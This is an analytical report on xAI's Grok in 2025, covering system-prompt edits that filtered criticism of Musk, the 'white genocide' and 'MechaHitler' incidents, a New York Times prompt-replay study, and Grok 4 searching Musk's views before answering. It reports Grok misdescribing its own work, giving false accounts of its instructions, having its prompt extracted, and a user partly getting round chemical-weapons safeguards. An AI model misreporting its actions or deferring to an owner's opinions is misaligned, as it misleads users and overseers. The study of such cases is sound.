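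Later events support the criticism of the process. DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI added measures to stop employees from editing the prompt without permission after another unauthorised change in May 2025. This suggests that xAI had not put adequate controls in place after the February incident three months earlier. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* also connected the May incident to the February filter, as part of a longer-running question about whether Musk or his lieutenants had meddled with Grok for political reasons.

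Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, complained separately about the remark on his company, calling it "next-level toxic behavior" for managers to blame an employee in public. Soto worked for a competitor and attached an email in which he had turned down an xAI recruiter, so he wasn't neutral, but his point about public blame doesn't depend on his motives. Nobody suggested that OpenAI had taught its staff to protect Musk, so the employee's previous job there doesn't explain the filter.

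Mowshowitz argued that even if the employee hadn't understood xAI's culture, letting such a person push a new system prompt alone was part of that culture. He suspected that the employee had understood it well and had tried to anticipate what Musk would want. He also raised the possibility that Musk or another leader had demanded an immediate fix. He had no direct evidence for either theory. The first is easier to believe because an employee could have seen unflattering posts about Musk and edited the prompt without being told to, which is consistent with everything Babuschkin wrote, including that Musk played no part. The second requires Babuschkin to have been wrong or untruthful about Musk.

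Mowshowitz also gave xAI credit for admitting the change and reversing it quickly instead of denying it. But he also cited Dean Ball, who asked readers to imagine the reaction if someone had found "do not criticize Sam Altman or Joe Biden" in an OpenAI prompt. Few people would have accepted that a recent hire from Google was to blame. The comparison is a fair test of whether readers hold both companies to the same standard, but it doesn't show who ordered the filter.

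Some critics contrasted the filter with Grok's willingness to help with dangerous requests. Around the same time, Ekenstam reported that Grok had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons. According to VentureBeat, he later wrote that xAI had added safeguards, though he could still partly get around them. xAI was therefore patching other embarrassing behaviour too, so speed alone doesn't show that it gave Musk's reputation special treatment, though the filter's wording is much stronger evidence that it did.

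Walls also raised a legal objection. Because Musk was then working for the Trump administration, Walls thought a filter on criticism of him might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. That argument would require proof that the government had some part in the filter. A decision by one employee of a private company, as Babuschkin described it, would not be enough.

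### How open the prompt was

The system prompt contained an instruction never to display it, which conflicted with Babuschkin's claim about open prompts. According to The Decoder, he explained that Grok might otherwise include its instructions in ordinary replies by accident. Mowshowitz found this partly convincing, but said xAI could have told Grok to discuss the guidelines only when a user explicitly asked for them. He also noted that the instruction didn't work, since users kept obtaining the prompt.

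xAI didn't start publishing its prompts until May 2025, so in February "open" could only mean that the company did little to stop people from extracting them. A user who didn't ask for the instructions would have received filtered answers with no notice that sources were missing. The discovery depended on someone becoming suspicious and on Grok copying the line accurately. It also helped that Grok displayed its reasoning, although Musk had said that xAI would hide some of it to keep competitors from training their models on it.

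At least one of the posts in which Babuschkin made this defence had been deleted by July 2025. Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, relied on a screenshot of the "now deleted" statement that xAI doesn't protect its system prompts. He gave no reason for the deletion, and it doesn't show that xAI had changed its policy.

### March 2025: Grok claims that xAI tried to change its answers

In March, xAI let people summon Grok in public by tagging its account on X. On March 25, Musk posted that rigorous adherence to truth was the only way to build safe AI. Grok called his claims about xAI's focus on truth exaggerated, according to International Business Times' *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk For 'Exaggerated' Comments*.

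The next day, Grok replied to a user who had thought the screenshots of it criticising Musk were fakes, because they didn't expect Musk to allow it to be programmed that way. The user was posting in one of several threads where people had asked Grok which politicians or writers their posts resembled. Mediaite's *Grok Reveals Elon Musk Has ‘Tried Tweaking My Responses’* notes that this user hadn't asked Grok anything, though an earlier post in the thread had tagged the account. Grok confirmed that it had labelled Musk the top misinformation spreader on X, citing his 200 million followers and "false claims like Tesla hype or fringe COVID takes". It added, "Despite xAI's attempts to tweak responses, Grok's stance persists".

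Another user warned Grok that Musk owned it and might turn it off. Grok answered that xAI had "tried tweaking my responses to avoid this", but that it stuck to the evidence. It predicted a big debate about "AI freedom vs. corporate power" if Musk did turn it off. Grok's replies attribute the tweaking to xAI, not to Musk personally as Mediaite's headline does.

*Elon Musk's Grok AI calls him 'top misinformation spreader'* (Gupta, 2025) reports that when someone asked for examples, Grok mentioned a false claim that Michigan had more voters than eligible residents and a fake image of Kamala Harris as a communist dictator. Grok cited the Center for Countering Digital Hate as saying that "these posts" had over a billion views and lacked fact-checks. Musk had posted about both subjects, but Grok's details were imprecise. The Center's total of 1.2 billion views covered 50 posts, not two, and according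 to PolitiFact, a claim Musk shared about Michigan's voter rolls did have a Community Note.

The claim about xAI's attempts is partly true. Babuschkin had confirmed that an employee changed the prompt after seeing negative posts about Grok's answers, and the line was plainly meant to affect what Grok reported about Musk. This is evidence of one attempt by one employee, but not of several attempts or a decision by the company as a whole. xAI did deliberately correct Grok with the death-penalty patch, but that concerned a different question. No outside evidence from March shows a further edit aimed at the misinformation answers.

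Grok could have learned of the February edit from public sources. It has no memory of earlier system prompts, since each conversation begins with the current one, but its search tool could find a month of news stories and X posts about the filter. "xAI tried to tweak Grok" is a reasonable, if careless, summary of them. The user had also raised the subject by remarking on how Musk had allowed Grok to be programmed.

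Grok had already misdescribed its own work in February, according to a reader who commented on Mowshowitz's review. The journalist Isaac Saul had asked it to check Musk's last 1,000 posts, and Grok reported that more than half were false or misleading. The commenter looked at the record of Grok's activity and found that it had consulted a set of unrelated articles and nothing on X.

Grok's claim that its stance had survived is also misleading, because by late March the instruction had been gone for a month. Webb's "notable contender" answer is better evidence that the stance persisted, because Grok gave it while the instruction was in place.

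By 13 April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer held this stance. It now called the question of who spreads the most misinformation inconclusive and suggested that people might apply the label "misinformation" to opinions outside a "mainstream narrative". Grok 2 and Grok 3 have different weights but both gave the new answer, so a shared instruction or a change in the search tool seems more likely than retraining both models. The Decoder inferred that xAI had made the change on purpose but reported no confirmation from the company.

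## May to July 2025: published prompts and changes made after Musk's complaints

In April, The Decoder found that Grok had softened its answer about misinformation, but nobody outside xAI could look up Grok's system prompts to see whether the company had changed them. xAI started publishing the prompts in May, after another edit went wrong in public.

### The "white genocide" replies

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white people there are victims of a campaign of racial killing. Platformer quotes Wired's examples, which include questions about Medicaid cuts and the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer. Musk is from South Africa and often shares such claims.

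xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the @grok prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had got around the company's code review. It didn't name the person. The hour made many people suspect Musk, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, though it is hardly evidence of who did it.

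The replies would have suggested a prompt edit even without xAI's statement. A system prompt goes to the model with every question, including questions about baseball, whereas a slanted web page should affect an answer only when a search finds it. Changes inside a model can also make it keep returning to one subject. In 2024, Anthropic amplified the part of its Claude model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot then brought up the bridge when people asked how to spend $10. But that method takes much more work than editing a prompt, and Grok's off-topic replies stopped within hours.

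xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it would hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, noted that this was the second apparent "lone wolf" change after the February source filter, and argued for audit trails. A public prompt file is a partial audit trail, because each edit leaves a dated record, provided that xAI posts the edit.

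### What the published prompts leave out

The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies it checked that had published their system prompts. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM, which scores AI developers on a list of yes-or-no disclosure indicators, gave xAI the point for disclosing its system prompt.

The report gave xAI no points on the first 24 indicators, which cover training data and most questions about computing power. The zeros for post-training matter more here. According to the report, xAI had not disclosed the stages of its training, the objective of each stage, or its instructions to the people who write or rate training examples. If xAI had told raters to prefer answers that express distrust of newspapers or flatter Musk, training would have built that preference into the model's weights, and nothing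 on GitHub would have shown it.

Companies score points on the indicators for disclosing information, whether or not it is accurate. xAI earned another point for describing how it wants Grok to respond, based on its statement that Grok is "maximally truth-seeking". The system-prompt indicator requires the full text for only one way of accessing the model, so a company can meet it even if its public collection of prompts has gaps, as xAI's did.

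xAI updated the prompt files on GitHub by hand, so an unchanged file is weak evidence that the live prompt hasn't changed. When Grok's political answers shifted over the weekend of 4 July, one user pointed out that the published prompts were still the same and suspected the search system instead. The user might have been right, but could equally have been reading an old copy.

### From "parroting legacy media" to the July prompt

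In June, a user on X complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support this, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. Musk joined the thread, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He had also objected to Grok's use of Rolling Stone and the media watchdog Media Matters as sources. In February, Grok had cited Rolling Stone, among other outlets, when it put Musk at the top of a list of misinformation spreaders.

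Musk complained more broadly that Grok was too "woke". Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that he agreed with right-wing critics who found the bot too liberal, and that he pledged to rid it of liberal ideas. Over the 4 July weekend he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users "should notice a difference".

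On 6 July, xAI added two instructions, which Willison copied in full. The first was to use diverse sources for questions on current events, subjective claims and statistics, and to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." Under the second, Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them well.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that the May prompt had already warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or the media. That wording left Grok to judge each report, but under the July wording it had to assume media bias before reading anything and did not have to mention the assumption to the user.

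Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the changes. The new line, which told Grok to assume that the media's viewpoints were biased, was very probably a response to Musk's complaint that Grok repeated the media, though an employee who had read his posts could have written it without an order from him. The timing alone would prove little, because Musk complained about Grok and xAI edited its prompts so often that some edits were bound to follow complaints.

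The line about the media didn't mention Musk, but it could have protected him in much the same way as the February filter, because it discounted opinions from the press, which had published most of the criticism of his posts. It should have had less effect on counts of false claims, since a count isn't a "subjective viewpoint", although a model might not apply that distinction reliably. Permission to be politically incorrect could have either reduced or increased criticism of Musk, because a bot with fewer inhibitions may also be ruder about its owner.

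Users noticed a political difference almost at once. Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* reproduces an exchange in which a user asked Grok whether electing more Democrats would be bad. Grok said yes, calling it "detrimental" and citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The user then asked the same about Republicans, and Grok said no, again citing Heritage, though it also mentioned a warning from the more liberal Brookings Institution. Asking about both parties is a better test than asking a single provocative question, but each question got only one answer, and the second came just after Grok had criticized the Democrats in the same thread.

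Grok hadn't become a reliable supporter of the right. Mowshowitz adds that it would still say Trump had gutted the National Weather Service and that people had died as a result.

When a user asked for evidence that Musk had been in contact with Jeffrey Epstein, Grok answered as if it were Musk: "I visited Epstein's NYC home once briefly". It then denied any wrongdoing, still in the first person, according to MS NOW. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that someone was interfering with what Grok treated as true. A simpler possibility is that Grok copied a statement by Musk without changing the pronouns.

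By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Late that day xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims, but it later blamed three other lines for the posts. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely cause than the deleted line. Grok credited Musk's "recent tweaks" with removing its "woke filters", according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. That remark is no stronger evidence than Grok's similar claims in March, since Musk had just announced on X that Grok had been improved. In the thread about the Democrats, Grok had said that "No code was changed for bias".

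The Decoder reported that the permission was still in the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released on the night of 9 July. On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt for the public bot that also contained the permission.

### The "biggest threat to Western civilization"

On 10 July, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest current threat to Western civilisation and explain how to reduce it. Latin Times quotes Grok's full answer as "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation", which most headlines shortened to misinformation. Grok cited the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025*, a list of top risks by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, and government threat assessments. The Daily Beast's *Musk Is Already Raging at His ‘Idiotic’ New-and-Improved AI Chatbot* (2025) adds that Grok drew on books about Trump's unpredictable leadership.

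The answer was awkward for Musk, though it didn't accuse him of anything. Grok had repeatedly named him as a leading source of misinformation on X, and one of its proposed remedies was to regulate social media and AI platforms, and he owned one of each. Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning."

xAI changed the prompt on 11 July. Grok's answer to the same question became "low fertility rates", according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Musk had long warned about falling birth rates. The Daily Beast lists them among the things he had called the biggest threat to Western civilisation, along with Democratic state judges and empathy.

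The question has no answer that anyone could check, although Musk's word "fix" suggests an error. Whether birth rates matter more than polarisation depends on what one values and how far ahead one looks. The June dispute over political violence was different, because researchers can count attacks and deaths, even if they argue about how to classify them. Grok's first answer could reasonably have been criticised for sounding more certain than its sources allowed, but replacing it with the owner's opinion doesn't solve that problem.

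According to The Decoder, the 11 July instructions called for more independence and told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". This could explain why Grok stopped relying on the World Economic Forum, but not why it then named fertility rather than war, climate change or artificial intelligence, since nothing in the quoted wording concerns birth rates.

The subject of fertility must have come from something else. Grok may have picked it up in training, since its training data includes posts from X, where Musk and his admirers often discuss birth rates. It could also have found such posts in a search, and Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own opinions before it answered. The prompt may also have contained an unpublished line on the subject, since xAI's collection has gaps. Asking the question with the published 11 July prompt and search turned off would show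 whether Grok needed a search to name fertility.

The model may also have changed between the two answers. The Daily Beast attributes the first answer to Grok 4, which had been released less than a day earlier, and xAI was making adjustments in the days after the release.

### The New York Times analysis

The New York Times made the most systematic study of these edits. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through the API with system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. They did this to approximate earlier versions of the public bot that xAI had since replaced.

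By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, chiefly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData, a blog on statistics and data graphics. That leaves no more than about six questions without a clear shift.

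| Prompt | What xAI changed | Answer reported for that date or version |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Published version after the "white genocide" replies | Wouldn't say whether left or right had been more violent "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Media viewpoints assumed to be biased; politically incorrect claims allowed | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" since 2016 |
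| 8 July | Permission for politically incorrect claims withdrawn | The number of genders is "potentially infinite" |
| 11 July | More independence; less trust in secondary sources | The idea of many genders is "subjective fluff"; there are two |
| 15 July | Earlier prompt restored, with the permission | – |

The examples in the table make Grok's shift to the right look more dramatic and more consistent than it was overall. Grok moved sharply to the right on gender within three days, but most of the answers that moved left were on social issues.

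The Decoder's summary says Grok still leaned left on social topics, whereas the Times wrote that its answers on those topics had moved left. Grok could lean left on abortion without its answers having changed, in which case the prompt had no effect. A move to the left would mean that the prompt had the opposite effect from the one Musk wanted. The Times saw the shift as showing the "potential limits" of his ability to alter Grok's behaviour.

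No published explanation accounts for the leftward movement in detail. Instructions to think independently and speak bluntly may have removed some of the hedging from Grok's answers, so that the views its weights made most likely came out more strongly. If those views were liberal on abortion and discrimination, the instructions would push those answers left. Chance may also have moved some answers, but probably not many, because the Times examined thousands of them, according to WBUR. If the reporters tested six versions, even 2,000 answers would come to about eight for each question and version.

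The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a product for businesses that runs without the public bot's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the public bot's slant came from deliberate editorial choices.

This result helps explain a disagreement about Grok's original politics. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Grok had always leaned further right than other chatbots. Max Read wrote in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that Grok's politics had until recently been "anodyne-liberal", like those of all the major chatbots, because of its training data and cautious fine-tuning. They could both be right if Hansen was describing the bot with its prompt and Read was describing the underlying model's tendencies.

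### Why replaying prompts isolates their effect

Comparing Grok's live answers from May and July doesn't isolate the effect of xAI's prompt edits. Between those dates xAI may also have retrained the model and may have altered its search tool, and the news Grok could find changed. Running the old prompts on one model removes most of these other differences. The weights and the question stay the same and only the prompt differs, so any difference larger than the random variation between answers comes from the prompt.

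To see what the method can miss, let *R*(*w*, *s*) be the share of a fixed set of questions that Grok answers from the right, given weights *w* and system prompt *s*. Suppose xAI used *w*₁ and *s*₁ in May and *w*₂ and *s*₂ in July. The change that users saw splits into two parts:

*R*(*w*₂, *s*₂) − *R*(*w*₁, *s*₁) = [*R*(*w*₁, *s*₂) − *R*(*w*₁, *s*₁)] + [*R*(*w*₂, *s*₂) − *R*(*w*₁, *s*₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new prompt on the old weights, and the second is the effect of the new weights under the new prompt. Running both prompts on the old model measures only the first effect.

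The choice of model matters because the same sentence can affect two models differently. Take these invented figures:

| | May prompt | July prompt |
|---|---|---|
| May weights | 30% | 40% |
| July weights | 35% | 60% |

Users would see a 30-point rise, from 30% to 60%. A reporter who replayed the prompts on the May model would find a 10-point rise and might conclude that retraining caused most of the change. On the July model, the reporter would find a 25-point rise and might attribute nearly all of the change to the prompt. The reporter would need all four figures to see that the new weights made Grok more responsive to the new prompt.

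Outsiders can fill in such a table only if xAI keeps old models available and labels them accurately. Stanford CRFM gave xAI no point for a versioning protocol, which is a published account of how a company names, updates and retires its models. A reporter who uses the API therefore can't be certain that the model has the same weights as the one @grok used on a given day in July.

Wyatt Walls, who had posted the screenshots of the February filter, thought Musk's posts suggested that xAI was fine-tuning Grok (training it further on selected examples). Experts told The American Prospect (2025) that Musk was almost certainly fine-tuning the model on human feedback, changing its system prompt, or both, to make it more right-wing. Unprompted Grok gave neutral answers, which is evidence against a strong political shift in that product's weights. But @grok could have run on a different model that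 had shifted. Training could also have made Grok more likely to follow political instructions without changing its answers when it had none.

The replay also depends on having the right prompt text. Walls noted that a larger edit two days before the withdrawal had removed warnings about trusting X posts and web search results, and xAI had left at least one line out of its published history. If the reporters used the published files, their version of the early July bot lacked that line. They also asked their questions in new conversations rather than in hostile threads on X.

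In the Times's test with the 16 May prompt, Grok refused to compare left-wing and right-wing political violence. In June, the live bot had told users that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, although xAI apparently hadn't yet replaced that prompt. The difference could be due to the wording of the question, the thread, a search or chance, so the prompt that xAI then changed may have had little effect on the answer that provoked Musk's complaint.

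The Times's questions covered political ideology, so we can't tell from its results whether Grok's answers about Musk became more favorable. To find out, someone would have had to rerun the same prompts with the question Koepnick asked in November 2024.

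## July 2025: Grok 4 searches for Musk's opinions before answering

On 10 July 2025, the day after xAI presented Grok 4, users on X noticed that the new model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Grok 4 displayed its searches alongside its reasoning trace, so these users could see more of what the model had done than the people who shared Grok's criticism of Musk in November 2024 could.

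### Willison's trace, line by line

Willison learned of the behaviour from Jeremy Howard, an Australian data scientist and entrepreneur. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a month's subscription and reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt with the prompt "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict ..." He admitted that this was a "gotcha question" but found the searches interesting.

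The trace began with three remarks, none of which mentioned Musk. Grok wrote that the user wanted a one-word answer, that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth", and that a search might help because the topic was controversial.

Grok then searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The "from:" operator limits a search to one account, so the second search could return only Musk's posts. The two searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts.

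Grok started these searches before writing any reason for them. It then wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence" and that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer", and it answered "Israel".

Musk's influence is a poor explanation for the searches. The Israeli prime minister and the American president have far more influence over the conflict, and Grok looked up neither. The list of retrieved pages and posts is stronger evidence than the reason Grok gave, because it shows what Grok looked for.

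Even so, the trace doesn't show that Musk's posts determined the answer. Grok might have answered "Israel" without reading them. To find out, someone would have had to ask the same question many times with the search tool turned off, or with Musk's posts replaced by somebody else's.

### Howard's count and the other tests

Howard had asked almost the same question. Of the 64 citations in his result, 54 concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). He found that Musk had written all of the X posts that Grok cited.

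Howard's count of 54 citations may overstate Grok's focus on Musk. A search limited to Musk's account returns only his posts, so one such search can fill most of a source list. Grok may have chosen to consult him only once or twice.

Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that the news site TechCrunch repeated the test on other subjects. When asked about Israel and Palestine, Grok noted that it would stay neutral and factual because the issue was sensitive, and then searched for Musk's views. It also searched for his views when TechCrunch asked for its stance on abortion and on US immigration. The immigration answer included a section on Grok's "alignment with xAI Founder's views", which described Musk as an advocate of "reformed, selective legal immigration". Grok didn't consult Musk's posts when TechCrunch asked about harmless topics.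 The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives the example of "What's the best type of mango?"

The news agency AFP found two more cases, described in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. When asked "Should we colonize Mars?", Grok looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject and gave his opinion as its main response. When asked whom it supported in New York's mayoral election, it checked the polls and then Musk's posts, the latest of which didn't mention the race. It still compared the candidates with him, and wrote that Democrat Zohran Mamdani's proposals, such as a $30-an-hour minimum wage, "could conflict with Elon's vision".

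AFP also reported that Grok didn't cite Musk in most of the agency's tests. None of the testers published a count of attempts, so the frequency of the behaviour is unknown. But Willison, TechCrunch and AFP each tried to reproduce what other people had reported, and all three succeeded. If Grok had searched for Musk's opinions in only one run out of ten, Willison would have had a 10% chance of seeing it on his first try.

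### "Who do you support" and "who should one support"

The same question could also lead Grok to a different source and the opposite answer. When the user @wasted_alpha asked whom it supported, again requesting a one-word answer, Grok searched X for posts by its own account. It found nothing recent, so it searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". The results included pages from Al Jazeera, NPR, CNN and Al-Monitor. Grok answered "Palestine" and added a Palestinian flag.

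Grok plausibly took its side from whichever sources it read, Musk's posts in one run and news coverage in the other. But there was only one answer of each kind, and a model about equally likely to take either side could have produced both by chance.

The same user noticed that Grok behaved very differently if the question began "who should one" instead of "who do you". When Willison tried "who should one", Grok ignored the request for a one-word answer, ran three web searches and two X searches, and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. Willison mentions no search for Musk's posts in this run.

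The table's "Balanced/Substantiated Reality" column mostly favoured Israel. For instance, Grok blamed the continuing conflict on Palestinian leaders' rejection of partition and credited Israel with trying to minimise civilian harm. If Grok leaned this way without consulting Musk's posts, they may have made little difference to its one-word answer, "Israel".

The wording probably mattered, but it may have had no effect. Willison knew of four runs of the "who do you" question, including his own, and Grok looked up Musk in three of them. If Grok did so 75% of the time regardless of wording, the probability that it would leave him out of two "should one" runs is 0.25², or about 6%. The sample is also tiny, and most of the runs were selected by people who had seen something odd.

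### What the prompt contained

Willison thought the simplest explanation would be an instruction to take Musk's opinions into account. Grok readily printed its system prompt, but the copy he posted under his username, simonw (2025), doesn't mention Musk. In it, xAI tells Grok not to bring up its instructions "unless the user explicitly asks for them", which Willison took as a sign that the company wasn't trying to hide them.

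A commenter on that copy pointed out that it was probably incomplete, because it lacked the specifications of Grok's tools. Those specifications could have included an instruction about Musk, but Willison had separately asked for the full instructions for the search tool, and they didn't mention him either. A longer copy of the Grok 4 prompt that circulated online lists "from:user" among the operators for searching X, but its sample query is about puppies and kittens, not Musk.

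Under its system prompt, Grok was supposed to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial subjects. Musk is not a party to the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, so Grok disregarded this instruction when it searched only his account.

All these copies came from Grok, and Grok's statements about its instructions aren't reliable. When an anonymous user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its prompt, it replied that it was unable to show it. The user asked whether its instructions forbade this, and Grok answered "Yes". Willison (2025) later added to *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the cause might be a display error, because the website seemed to mishandle the markup tags in the prompt. If so, the "Yes" was false. Grok also denied to AFP that its programming included instructions to consult Musk, but this is weak evidence for the same reason.

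xAI's remedy is stronger evidence. If a hidden line had caused the searches, xAI could have deleted it, as it had done in February. Instead, it added a line telling Grok not to rely on Musk's beliefs.

### From "built by xAI" to Musk's views

Willison's "best guess" was that Grok combined the first sentence of its prompt, "You are Grok 4 built by xAI," with information from its training that Musk owned xAI. On this account, when a user asked for its opinion and it had none, it searched for Musk's. Willison called this a "weird sense of identity" and thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended it.

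In his own trace, Grok gave Musk's influence as the reason and didn't mention that Musk owned the company. The link to xAI is clearer in another user's trace, which Engadget quoted: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

The prompt therefore probably contributed to the behaviour, even though it didn't name Musk. Its first line told Grok its identity, which it could reason from, and the instruction on controversial subjects encouraged it to search. The accompanying line about biased media viewpoints may also have led Grok to trust newspapers less than individuals.

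Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, offered a slightly different explanation in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Ringer thought Grok took "Who do you support?" to mean "Who does xAI's leadership support?" On this reading, Grok was reporting the company's opinion rather than forming its own.

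If either explanation is right, the wording "who should one" would stop the searches for Musk, because the question is no longer about Grok or xAI. The immigration answer fits Willison's explanation a little better, because a model that was only reporting the company's position would not need to write about its own "alignment" with Musk.

### Whether post-training rewarded agreement with Musk

The main alternative explanation is that xAI trained Grok to agree with Musk, on purpose or by accident. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, told The Journal that strange behaviour like this had usually come from system prompt changes, but that this one "seems baked into the core of Grok", though he didn't know how.

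Outsiders couldn't check how Grok 4 was trained, because xAI released it without a model card and, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, didn't disclose its training methods or datasets. The same article describes Grok 4 as designed to weigh posts by X users, including Musk. xAI later treated the searches for Musk's opinions as a fault, so if it did design Grok to weigh posts from X, it either hadn't meant to single him out or didn't want to defend doing so.

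There is evidence that Musk and xAI wanted to influence Grok's politics through training. In June, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training it. According to PolitiFact, the replies included the false claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. The request doesn't show which replies, if any, xAI used.

xAI's instructions to its tutors, the workers who judge Grok's answers, are more direct evidence. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes a training document under which Grok should answer "a hard yes" when someone asks whether racism can affect white people. The document classed an answer about the effects of racism on marginalised groups as a violation. Another example asked whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would cause more harm. The approved answer acknowledged that misgendering can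 be hurtful, but explained that the scale of harm would be very different.

These examples reward positions on particular subjects, some of which Musk shares, rather than agreement with Musk himself. A model that had learned his positions this way would have less need to look them up.

Training could still have taught Grok to search for Musk's views without anyone asking for it. If tutors tended to prefer political answers close to Musk's views, and Grok could search while producing the answers they rated, then answers it wrote after reading Musk's posts would have earned higher ratings on average. Training would then have made such searches more common. No source shows that this happened, but it would not be visible in the system prompt if it had.

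| Observation | If Grok reasoned from "built by xAI" | If training rewarded agreement with Musk |
|---|---|---|
| "Who should one support" produced a broad comparison | Expected | Surprising, unless the rewards covered only questions about Grok's own views |
| One run looked for Grok's past statements and answered "Palestine" | Expected | Surprising, though training rarely makes a behaviour universal |
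| Grok consulted Musk on whether "we" should colonise Mars | Not expected | Expected |
| Grok compared a mayoral candidate with "Elon's vision" | Expected | Expected |
| Grok didn't consult Musk about mangoes | Expected | Expected, if the rewards covered only politics |

The Mars question fits Willison's explanation least well, because it doesn't ask for Grok's opinion. But Musk founded a rocket company to settle Mars, so any chatbot with a search tool might look up what he says about it. The run in which Grok searched for its own statements is harder to explain by a reward for agreeing with Musk. Overall, Willison's explanation fits the published runs better.

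The two explanations are compatible. A model can know who owns xAI without adopting the owner's opinions, so something in Grok's weights must have led it to treat Musk's views as relevant to its own. Post-training is an obvious possible source. Even if Willison was right about Grok's reasoning, xAI may have encouraged that reasoning by accident.

A developer could have tested whether Grok 4 searched for Musk's views because of its stated identity or because of its training. The developer would write a prompt saying that a different company and owner were behind Grok, then ask the same political questions with search available. If Grok looked up the new owner's views, it would be reasoning from its stated identity. If it still looked up Musk's, training would be the more likely cause, although the weights might also have retained the fact that he owns Grok. Asking ChatGPT the same questions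 and checking whether it looked up Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, would show whether the habit was peculiar to Grok.

### xAI's explanation and the "independent analysis" line

On 15 July, xAI said it had found and mitigated "a couple of issues" with Grok 4. In one, the model had searched for a surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The other was the search for Musk's opinions. According to xAI, when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion but, identifying itself as Grok 4 by xAI, searched for what the company or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company".

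xAI's explanation is essentially what Willison had guessed four days earlier. xAI was much better placed to confirm it, since it could inspect the training and run the model with different prompts, but it didn't mention any such test in its statement. The company also stood to benefit from an explanation in which nobody had taught Grok to defer to its owner. It described Grok's reasoning but didn't explain why Grok would try to align itself with xAI.

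xAI corrected the behaviour at the level of the prompt. Willison (2025) copied the new line from GitHub. It required Grok's responses to come from "your independent analysis", and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". If a user asked about such preferences, Grok was to give its own reasoned perspective. The mention of "past Grok" also covered the run that had ended in "Palestine".

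In a separate file, xAI told Grok that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on its identity, behaviour or preferences, and that it should rely on its "own knowledge and values" and avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked", so that users couldn't make Grok search either.

Asking a language model for "independent analysis" is odd, because its answers always depend on its training and input. If training had moved Grok towards Musk's opinions, the new line would stop the searches but leave those opinions in place, and users would lose the most visible sign of his influence.

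A copy of the prompt for Grok 4.2, dated 17 February 2026, still required independent analysis but narrowed the ban on relying on Musk's, xAI's or Grok's own earlier beliefs. The ban now applied only when the user asked for a personal opinion, the topic was politically contentious and the question didn't require a search.

The ban applied only when all three conditions held. "Should we colonize Mars?" would probably fall outside it, because the question doesn't ask for a personal opinion. The question about the New York election might too, since a useful answer requires current information. Such exceptions are reasonable because Musk's statements are relevant evidence about his own companies' plans, and a strict reading of the July line could have kept Grok from using them.

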